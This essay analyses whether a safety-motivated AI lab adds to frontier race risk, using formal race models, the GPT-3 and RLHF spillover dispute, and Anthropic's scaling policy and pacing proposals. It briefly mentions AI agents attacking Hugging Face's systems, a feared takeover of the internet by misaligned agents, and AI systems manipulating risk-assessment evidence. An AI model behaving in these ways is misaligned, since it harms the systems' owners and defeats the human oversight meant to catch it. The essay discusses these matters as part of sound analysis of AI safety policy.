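The steady rate is a big simplification. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates the engineering of machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. If risk is concentrated this way, a lab that holds somebody else's place at the right time could achieve most of the −4 in a few months, while one that holds it too early could achieve almost nothing.

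### Which kind of contestability the frontier has

So far, newcomers to the frontier seem mostly to have joined the leaders rather than replaced them. In mid-2023 no other company's model was within six points of GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but by the first half of 2026 five companies had models at or near the lead. OpenAI stayed at the frontier when Anthropic arrived, and Anthropic was still among the leaders almost three years after it first took the lead. Mistral fell behind, but no other company clearly displaced it.

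Growing demand may explain this, since in Baumol's theory a bigger market has room for more firms. If spending on AI stopped growing, the number of positions might become fixed and the slot account would fit better.

A new lab can also take resources from existing labs without displacing any of them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety, so a newcomer adds nothing to the pool. Gan assumes instead that each lab has its own compute, so a newcomer increases the total. The fixed pool seems a better description of the next few months, because chip factories can't expand quickly. Over several years, high demand leads manufacturers to make more chips, and the new lab's purchases add to the industry's total compute.

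Both papers still conclude that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In the fixed-pool model, adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed without changing the total.

### Racing pressure in a crowded field

A defender of premise 4 can accept that a new lab displaces nobody and still argue that one more competitor hardly matters when there are already many. One simple measure of racing pressure supports this. If *n* evenly matched labs compete for a prize, each already has a 1/*n* chance of winning, so the most it can gain by going faster is the remaining 1 − 1/*n*. If pressure is proportional to this possible gain, the *n*th lab raises it by

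(1 − 1/*n*) − (1 − 1/(*n* − 1)) = 1/(*n*(*n* − 1))

A fourth lab adds 0.083 and a twenty-first adds 0.0024, which is 35 times less.

Gan's calculations show a similar levelling off. Each lab in the model chooses what share of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab. With two labs, each devotes 11% of its compute to this and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%. A fifth lab changes nothing, because the first four are already going as fast as they can.

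These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would spend 50% on research. The result for four and five labs also depends on assuming that the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so that a new lab adds risk only by making all the labs move faster.

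### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

The best-known model of this kind comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

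A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting a rival win, so the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

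*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. When *μ* equals *e*, the probability is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 67% for three teams, 75% for four and 95% for twenty-one.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each has less to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a team's expected payoff as

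E[safety] · (1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) · (1 − *e*))

where E[safety] is the probability of avoiding disaster. At full enmity the second term vanishes, and a team in a field of twenty can expect only a twentieth of the value of a safe outcome. It therefore gives up little by gambling. The formula also depends on a disaster hurting every team equally. A team that expected to suffer more than its rivals from its own accident would be more careful.

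The risk added by each extra team doesn't always decline so smoothly. If *μ* is 1 and enmity is only 0.5, two teams take complete precautions and the risk is zero. A third team raises it to 33% and a fourth to 50%. So a newcomer can matter a great deal if it turns a relaxed contest into a race. This is relevant to judging a lab that had only one or two serious competitors when it was founded.

The result changes if every team's capability is public. The most capable team then always wins, and it needs only enough of a lead to make it pointless for the second team to take risks to catch up. It chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead in capability. The gap between the top two teams is usually smaller when there are more teams. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk is 75% for three teams and 80% for four.

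Contestability matters in this version even when the number of teams stays the same. Fast followers are close behind the leader, so *Δ* is small. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. The safety-motivated lab's 6 units of risk can therefore change with competition. If close competitors made it behave more like the rival and raised its risk to 9, its effect would shrink from −4 to −1 under the slot account and grow from +6 to +9 under the additive account.

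If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 3.0% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five. But when capability matters less and taking risks matters more, at *μ* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. AI companies today see a good deal of each other's released models and much less of their unreleased ones, so they are somewhere between the public and private versions.

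The model describes a single race with one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. That helps explain why the twenty-first team adds so little risk. The total risk can't exceed 100%, and twenty teams already bring it close to that.

### Every lab as a possible source of accidents

Real AI companies release one model after another, and a company in fourth place can also have an accident. Suppose that each lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* labs does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and a lab that joins *m* others adds

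0.01 · 0.99ᵐ

The added risk falls only because one of the other labs might have caused the catastrophe anyway. It falls so slowly that halving it would take 69 other labs.

| Labs after the newcomer joins | Racing pressure it adds | Accident risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.97% |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.96% |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.91% |
| 21 | 0.0024 | 0.82% |

So "one more lab hardly matters" may be true of racing pressure and false of accidents. The two can also combine. Suppose that racing pressure determines how careless each lab is, so that each has a risk of *c*(1 − 1/*n*). As long as the risks are small, the total for *n* labs is about

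*n* · *c*(1 − 1/*n*) = *c*(*n* − 1)

Each newcomer then adds *c* to the total risk, whether it is the fourth lab or the twenty-first. Its own risk is *c*(1 − 1/*n*), and the other *c*/*n* comes from existing labs becoming slightly more careless. The extra pressure on each existing lab shrinks as the field grows, but it affects more labs.

Gan also tries a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. Racing pressure peaks at three labs and then declines, because each lab's expected share of the prize shrinks while it still has a business to lose in a catastrophe. Total risk still rises with each added lab up to five, the most Gan tried.

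The weak point of these calculations is the assumption that accidents at different labs are independent. Labs use similar designs, training methods and data, so several might miss the same flaw. If half of each lab's 1% came from a flaw that all of them shared, a fourth lab would add only about 0.49%. If the whole 1% did, a fourth lab would add nothing. Shared methods are also one of the main reasons followers catch up so fast, so the best reason to think positions are contestable also suggests that the labs' risks overlap.

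But shared risks also affect how companies behave. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can either release an AI system at once or spend a period testing it. The first to release gains a larger share of the market. A firm can withdraw an unsafe system, but only after it has done some harm. Releasing early is most profitable when both systems turn out to be safe, because the firm then has a head start over a rival that is also in the market. That outcome becomes more likely as the two firms' risks become more closely linked, which strengthens the temptation to release too soon.

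Competition can also delay release in the same model. A firm whose system is very similar to its rival's can wait and see what happens to the rival's customers. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe system rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting for each other, and finally to not releasing at all in the first period. The model allows a firm to withdraw a dangerous system after it causes harm, so this kind of learning would not help against an irreversible catastrophe.

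A lab behind the frontier does not always add accident risk of its own. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that danger depends on how far the most advanced firm's capability exceeds a slowly rising safety threshold. In one pattern they describe, the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. The rival always races. A follower in this model increases the danger only by catching up and ending the leader's pause, which a fast follower does sooner.

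This seems a reasonable description of dangers that only the most capable system could pose. It describes misuse poorly, because a criminal can do harm with last year's model if its safeguards are weak.

### Agreements among many labs

Some people worry more about coordination than about pressure or accidents. In an online discussion about whether the world would be safer if OpenAI took over Anthropic, one participant argued that companies have more reason to invest in safety in a race of two than in a race of three. The participant reasoned that each company is 1.5 times as likely to win and enjoy the benefits, and that two companies can reach an agreement more easily than three.

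As the number of labs grows, the harm from adding another falls more slowly for agreements to slow down than for racing pressure. If an agreement needs every lab's consent and each lab independently has a 90% chance of consenting, three labs agree 73% of the time and four agree 66% of the time. With twenty labs the chance is already only 12%, and a twenty-first lowers it to 11%.

Another participant thought the takeover would achieve nothing because the remaining companies would keep racing, but that Alphabet taking over both OpenAI and Anthropic would help substantially. The formula for racing pressure gives this view some support. Going from five labs to four lowers the pressure by 0.05, and going from five to three lowers it by 0.13, more than twice as much.

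### How careful a newcomer would have to be

All the calculations so far treat the new lab as a typical competitor, but a safety-motivated lab is meant to behave differently. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project could make the race safer in some circumstances. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* also reports their view that if one company can convincingly commit to moving carefully, its competitors should slow down too.

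A small example shows how much a newcomer might have to spend on safety to offset the pressure it adds. Suppose the industry has 12 units of resources, and that labs spend a fraction 1 − 1/*n* of what they have on speed and the rest on safety, where *n* is the number of labs. Three labs spend 8 units on speed and 4 on safety. A fourth joins and takes a quarter of the resources. The original three now have 9 units between them and, under greater pressure, spend only 2.25 on safety. To restore the original total, the newcomer has to spend at least 1.75 of its 3 units on safety, or 58%, which is more than twice the 25% that its competitors spend. These fractions are invented, but they show that a newcomer can be somewhat more careful than its competitors and still leave the industry spending less on safety than before.

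In Gan's results, the chance of catastrophe is 68% if two labs race and a third puts only 10% of its compute into capability research. That is 7 percentage points lower than if all three labs race, and 15 points higher than with only the two racing labs. So the third lab reduces risk if it replaces a racing competitor and increases risk if it joins the other two. The size of the increase is uncertain because much of it arises from Gan's choice to divide the industry's danger equally among the labs' projects, which makes each lab pay less attention to its own contribution when there are three.

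Gan is also less optimistic that caution spreads. When one of *N* labs slows down slightly, the others do the same only if the commercial prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value of the rest of a lab's business. That threshold is 3 times for three labs, 8 times for four and 15 times for five. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. A lab's good example would therefore have less influence in a crowded field, which makes premise 4 more plausible for one of the main benefits that Anthropic claims.

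Danger might not deter newcomers either. Firms normally stop entering a market when they no longer expect to gain. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once there are enough competitors, firms keep racing towards human-level AI even though they expect it to do more harm than good. As Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago, a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. New firms could therefore keep entering well after every company would prefer a smaller race.

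### Spillover from a leader to its followers

A commentary in Lawfare argues that racing ahead in AI often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind, contrary to the usual picture of an AI race, because other developers quickly copy, distil and reverse-engineer advances. In the three-lab example, copying let the slowest lab arrive six months sooner than it would have alone.

Suppose, using the original numbers, that four followers copy the safety-motivated lab and each adds half a unit of risk because it gets the lab's advances sooner. The lab's total rises from 6 to 8. Suppose the rival would have shared more of its methods, so that each follower would have added a full unit and the rival's total would have been 14. The slot account now gives 8 − 14 = −6, and the additive account gives +8. If anyone can enter and the lab delays the rival by only six months, the lab prevents 1.4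 of the rival's 14 units, and the net effect is +6.6.

All three results are further from zero than before. This is a problem for the original argument, which starts from the claim that capabilities spread within months. Fast diffusion makes a lab easier to replace, but it also widens the effect of everything the lab discovers. Followers may also copy a lab's capabilities without its safeguards, so risks can spread more easily than precautions.

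The effect is smaller if followers have another leader to copy. If that leader would have made the same discovery two months later, followers gain only about two months from the first leader's discovery. Spillover is therefore largest when a lab finds something its closest competitors were not about to find.

Diffusion might also discourage leaders from racing. Gan considers an extreme case in which every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. No lab can get ahead by going faster, so the labs choose the same slow pace they would choose by agreement. Real diffusion is much slower. In Gan's main calibration, a six-month head start raises a lab's odds against an otherwise equal competitor by 57%, so leaders would still have a good reason to hurry if followers took half a year to catch up. Gan also points out that published discoveries would reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

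### The dispute over scaling and GPT-3

The most detailed argument about spillover concerns the people who later founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020, he and several other future founders published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with size, training data and compute. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use ten thousand advanced chips at once, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot.

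Critics say that this work sped up the whole field by proving that scaling worked and showing competitors how to do it. The journalist Karen Hao reports that DeepMind decided to put more resources into large language models because of GPT-3. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, urged colleagues to pool their compute for one giant model. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, and Chinese technology companies took more interest in large models.

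Hao also reports that most of these companies did not change course immediately. Google's leaders rejected Dean's proposal, Meta's leaders were not interested, and the Chinese companies treated large models as one project among many. They decided to spend heavily only in response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

Competitors' slow response to GPT-3 gives both sides some support. If they would not follow even after seeing GPT-3, they were unlikely to have built it themselves at about the same time, so Amodei's team was hard to replace. But the slow response also means that GPT-3 had less spillover at first than the critics suggest. Its largest effect probably came through ChatGPT, which other people at OpenAI built on GPT-3's successors after Amodei had left.

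Amodei's defenders also argued that somebody had to reach large models first to make them safe. Amodei himself wanted OpenAI to scale quickly without releasing the result immediately. His plan depended on OpenAI's willingness to wait, but the company began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020.

The other argument was that if developers had waited, chips would have kept improving, and the first company to try scaling could have made a much larger jump. Gradual progress gives society more time to adapt to each step. Critics replied that buying chips encourages manufacturers to make more and better ones, so early scaling also increased the hardware available later. One defender accepted this but thought early development still made progress start sooner and proceed more gradually. Nobody in the discussion could measure which effect was larger.

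A parallel dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety researchers at OpenAI, including Paul Christiano, helped invent RLHF, and ChatGPT relied on it. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). In the discussion of the post, he was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised total investment in AI by $10 billion, or 2 to 5%. He guessed that this much extra investment might bring human-level AI one or two weeks closer, though he thought ChatGPT had also sped up progress in other ways.

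Christiano also thought someone else would probably have used RLHF. He pointed out that John Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have used RLHF or something equally good. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* quotes the post as an example of the dangerous argument that advancing capabilities does little harm if others would soon do the same work.

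Christiano's point about Schulman is convincing for RLHF. But in Christiano's own account, Schulman turned to language models because GPT-3 had succeeded. The RLHF work was easy to replace partly because other safety-minded researchers had helped to build GPT-3. Someone who excuses each step by saying that others were about to take it can overlook the earlier steps that put those others in a position to take it.

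Estimates of the acceleration in this dispute range from a week or two, for the investment that ChatGPT attracted, to at least a few years, one critic's guess at how much sooner a product like ChatGPT arrived because OpenAI existed. The two estimates measure different effects, and neither comes from a detailed calculation. Still, even a short acceleration applies to every developer that follows, and followers now respond much faster. GPT-3 took 29 months and a second demonstration to lead to heavy spending across the industry, while DeepSeek matched o1 in four months.

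### When one lab matters little

The slot half of premise 4 holds if the number of positions is fixed and the lab soon loses its own, as in the −0.4 case. It also holds if the lab and its replacement would behave almost identically, no matter how long the lab keeps its position.

The additive half needs different conditions. There must already be many competitors, so that another adds little pressure. Most of the newcomer's accidents must be ones that somebody else would have had anyway, or its models must be too weak to cause a catastrophe. And others must have been about to make the same discoveries, so that followers gain nothing by copying the newcomer.

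A small company that adapts other developers' open-weight models comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It joins a large field and produces few methods that others need. It could still release something dangerous, but so could dozens of others working from the same weights.

A lab at the frontier does not meet these conditions. Only about five developers can contest the lead, and the fifth raises racing pressure from 0.75 to 0.80, or about 7%. If accidents are independent, the fifth developer adds almost as much accident risk as it would if no other lab existed. Its discoveries also reach the followers within months.

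The two halves of the premise are also hard to combine, because the first requires a limited number of places and the second requires a crowd. Someone who believes that one lab makes little difference "either way" has to say which condition describes the frontier, since a field with five serious contenders and room for a sixth meets neither condition.

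## What a short lead is worth

Someone who accepts premise 3 still expects a missing lab's replacement to arrive somewhat late, but in the argument, the months in between are worth almost nothing. That would be true for most products, since it hardly matters whether a better spreadsheet program comes out in March or July. In AI, the value of those months depends on how far the leader gets and how it uses the time.

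### A four-month lag at two speeds

A follower's gap in capability is its lag multiplied by the pace of progress. At the current 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a follower with a four-month lag is behind by

14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points

Now suppose leading models take over much of the work of AI research and the pace doubles. If the follower stays exactly four months behind, its gap grows to 9.3 points.

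| Pace of the frontier | Gap at a four-month lag | Lag that equals 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 4.7 points | 3 months |
| 28 points a year | 9.3 points | 6 weeks |

The last column is relevant to premise 2. The five contenders of early 2026 all released a model within 3.5 points of the leader. At the present pace of progress, a developer can be three months behind the leader and still come that close, but at twice the pace it could be only six weeks behind. Frontier positions would then be harder to contest even if followers copied as quickly as they do today.

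Assuming a constant lag is also generous to the follower, because it requires the follower to double its pace four months after the leader does. Suppose it can't. The leader starts at 160 points and gains 28 in a year, while the follower starts at 155.3 and gains 14. After a year the gap is 18.7 points, four times what it was. The leader reached the follower's new level after four months, eight months before the follower did, so the lag has doubled.

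Whether a follower could keep up depends partly on whose models it can use for research. If the leader sells its best model, the follower's researchers can use it too, but they may not be able to afford as many copies. For that reason, Epoch AI thinks the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April 2026 it thought the gains from using AI in research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. A leader would gain even more by restricting its strongest model to its own staff.

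By September, Anthropic's chief executive had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI (Amodei, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, sets the threshold for this kind of acceleration at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant twice the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. Productivity is probably easier to double, since researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips to finish their experiments.

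In February, Anthropic judged under an older test that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Both Amodei's claim and the February judgement are a company's reports about itself. A company may want investors to believe that its models speed up research, but it may also want to avoid the obligations that come with crossing a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic rewrote the policy in February partly because the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached thresholds, since doing so would trigger expensive precautions or even a pause.

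Epoch's index, an outside check, has risen steadily since September 2024, with no sign of a sustained doubling. This doesn't refute Amodei, since an acceleration that began in the summer of 2026 would have had little time to appear in released models. But the larger gap in the table is still a forecast, and for now a four-month lead is worth about five points.

### Spending a lead on caution

A company that is four months ahead of everyone could test its model for four more months and still release it first. Anthropic's policy promises to use a lead in a similar way if the company has or will soon have a model that crosses the doubling threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant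 lead". The policy does not define a significant lead in months.

Anthropic also makes a promise that applies if every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can show that it has catastrophic risk under control. In that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can do so. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a pause might be most valuable and Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

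Anthropic defends this omission by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said in February that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic can still pause whenever it likes, and a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so in cases the promises do not cover. Outsiders would find this statement of intent hard to enforce.

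The policy also allows Anthropic to defend a risky model partly by arguing that other developers' models pose much of the same risk anyway. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, and it resembles the reasoning behind premises 3 and 4. A company that argues this way is judging how replaceable it is, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. The policy therefore requires Anthropic to explain how its models and precautions compare with its competitors', and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve.

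One critic doubts that Anthropic will have much of a lead to give up, because the rest of the world is racing in the same direction. The critic believes the company would stop at some level of danger, but expects a long period before then when the danger is debatable and a less scrupulous rival is still training its next model. Anthropic never held first place for long in the record of leading models up to June 2026, which supports the doubt about its lead. Employees who own shares would also lose money if the company gave up its position.

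Several leaders that wait together can delay much longer before a rival catches up than one that waits alone. In the earlier three-lab example, if only Lab A holds back, it has two months before Lab B arrives. If A and B both hold back and keep their methods secret, Lab C has nothing to copy and arrives in month 10 instead of month 4.

Whether American developers act together or alone could make just as large a difference in practice. ChinaTalk has estimated how far behind Chinese developers would be if they could not follow so closely. On that estimate, American developers acting together could hold back for about a year before a Chinese developer caught up, while one acting alone might have only weeks before another American developer overtook it.

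Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that even a few months with roughly human-level AI could yield "millions of person-years" of work, including better alignment research and risk assessment. A million person-years in four months would take three million AI copies working continuously at a human pace. People would still have to decide whether to trust the results. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems doing much of the research behind a risk assessment might be able to manipulate the evidence. Careful checking could therefore use up much of the time saved.

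### How Amodei's plan treats followers

In the September essay, Amodei proposed that developers improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. No single lab has a lead that long, so the plan depends on other developers slowing down too.

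He treats American and other democratic developers as partners who would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. That support may be hard to get. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a Reuters report that President Trump opposes a slowdown because he wants to protect the American lead over China, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

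Amodei also wants governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian countries, but his plan does not depend on one. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible to give themselves "breathing room". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists ways to do this, including restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic hopes such measures will secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which happens to be the time Amodei wants for safety work.

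Some of these measures would delay C only if A and B keep selling their models. A ban on distillation might then delay C from month 4 to month 10, but it would add no delay if A and B were already withholding their models, because C would have nothing to distil. Having fewer chips would slow C down in both cases, because C would need longer to develop a model on its own. So defences against distillation are most useful if leaders continue to release new models, and chip restrictions matter more if they stop.

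If American labs released less, foreign followers might slow down too, as in ChinaTalk's illustration. *America First*, a newsletter essay, raises the same possibility but calls it speculation. It proposes testing the idea by measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models' public capabilities. It also observes that labs could slow their public releases without slowing their internal progress much. That would protect a lead, but it would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, AI that improves itself faster than its developers can understand it.

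The value of a national lead is disputed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in and how long it would have to last. He also doubts that a marginally better model would bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He then asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to override all of those.

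These objections are strongest against a lead as a source of power. If a company uses its lead for testing, the lead only has to last until the tests are finished, and the company doesn't have to dominate anyone. It needs the lead only if it would otherwise have skipped the tests to stay ahead.

### Influence without first place

A lab can also affect others without being first. Karnofsky said in an interview that there were ways to reduce AI risk that only "a competitive frontier AI company" could use. A company can be a few months behind the leader and still be competitive.

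One way is to develop safety measures so cheap that competitors have little reason not to adopt them. Karnofsky's examples include Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. A follower or a university could also invent such a filter, but they may lack proof that it works on a popular product without annoying customers, which a company close to the frontier can supply. A follower six to eight months behind with millions of users could probably supply that proof too, though its competitors might doubt that the filter would work on stronger models.

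Another way is to use a lab's responsible practices to attract staff, so that competitors have to improve their practices to hire good people. This depends more on how close the lab is to the frontier. Karnofsky expects some researchers to choose whichever companies are at the frontier, so a lab far behind would have trouble attracting them however responsible it was. But a lab close enough to compete for staff also competes for customers. The critic who doubted Anthropic's lead thinks the company's presence still pushes OpenAI to release products with somewhat less care.

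The clearest recent case of a competitor following Anthropic's example is the use of outside evaluators. In the September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of them ongoing, employee-like access to check whether the company kept its safety promises, much as government supervisors sometimes work among a bank's staff. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would do the same.

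This promise alone is weak evidence of changed practice. OpenAI might have brought in evaluators anyway, since its agents had just attacked Hugging Face's systems in a serious incident, and Altman also said that slowing the frontier had been a main topic at the company for weeks. In a later essay, Amodei went beyond voluntary promises and included embedded evaluators among his proposed principles for legislation, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

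Anthropic's earlier attempt to lead by example went worse. Its scaling policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, until a new version dropped that commitment in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who took significant responsibility for the change, wrote that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its promises if other developers did not make similar ones, but he accepted that the company had given people the impression of a firmer promise. The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers considered the change a broken commitment, and asks why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't.

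Some precautions set a company back more than others, which probably explains much of the contrast. OpenAI can admit a few evaluators without losing its place, but a company that stops training while its rivals continue may lose its place within weeks. Competitors are therefore more likely to copy a leader's precautions if doing so barely sets them back, and being first does not change that. A law could change it by requiring every company to take the more burdensome precautions at the same time.

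The remaining way Karnofsky gives is to inform the public and governments about what advanced models can do. Being early is valuable here. In September, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If a lab could study the necessary capabilities only in its own models, and those models were six to eight months behind, its warning might arrive at about the same time as the attack.

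Research on less urgent questions can wait. Amodei compares safety work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A follower that matches these models half a year later will have much the same material to study. It would miss problems that appear only in newer models, but many of its findings about training and testing models should still be useful.

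A lab does not need its own frontier model if another developer will let it or an outside investigator examine one. The independent evaluator METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face without building any of the models involved. If every leading developer let evaluators in and allowed them to publish their findings, the public would depend much less on a safety-motivated lab for early warnings. Amodei's first step could therefore weaken one of the best reasons for Anthropic to stay near the frontier, but only if evaluators get the access the companies have promised.
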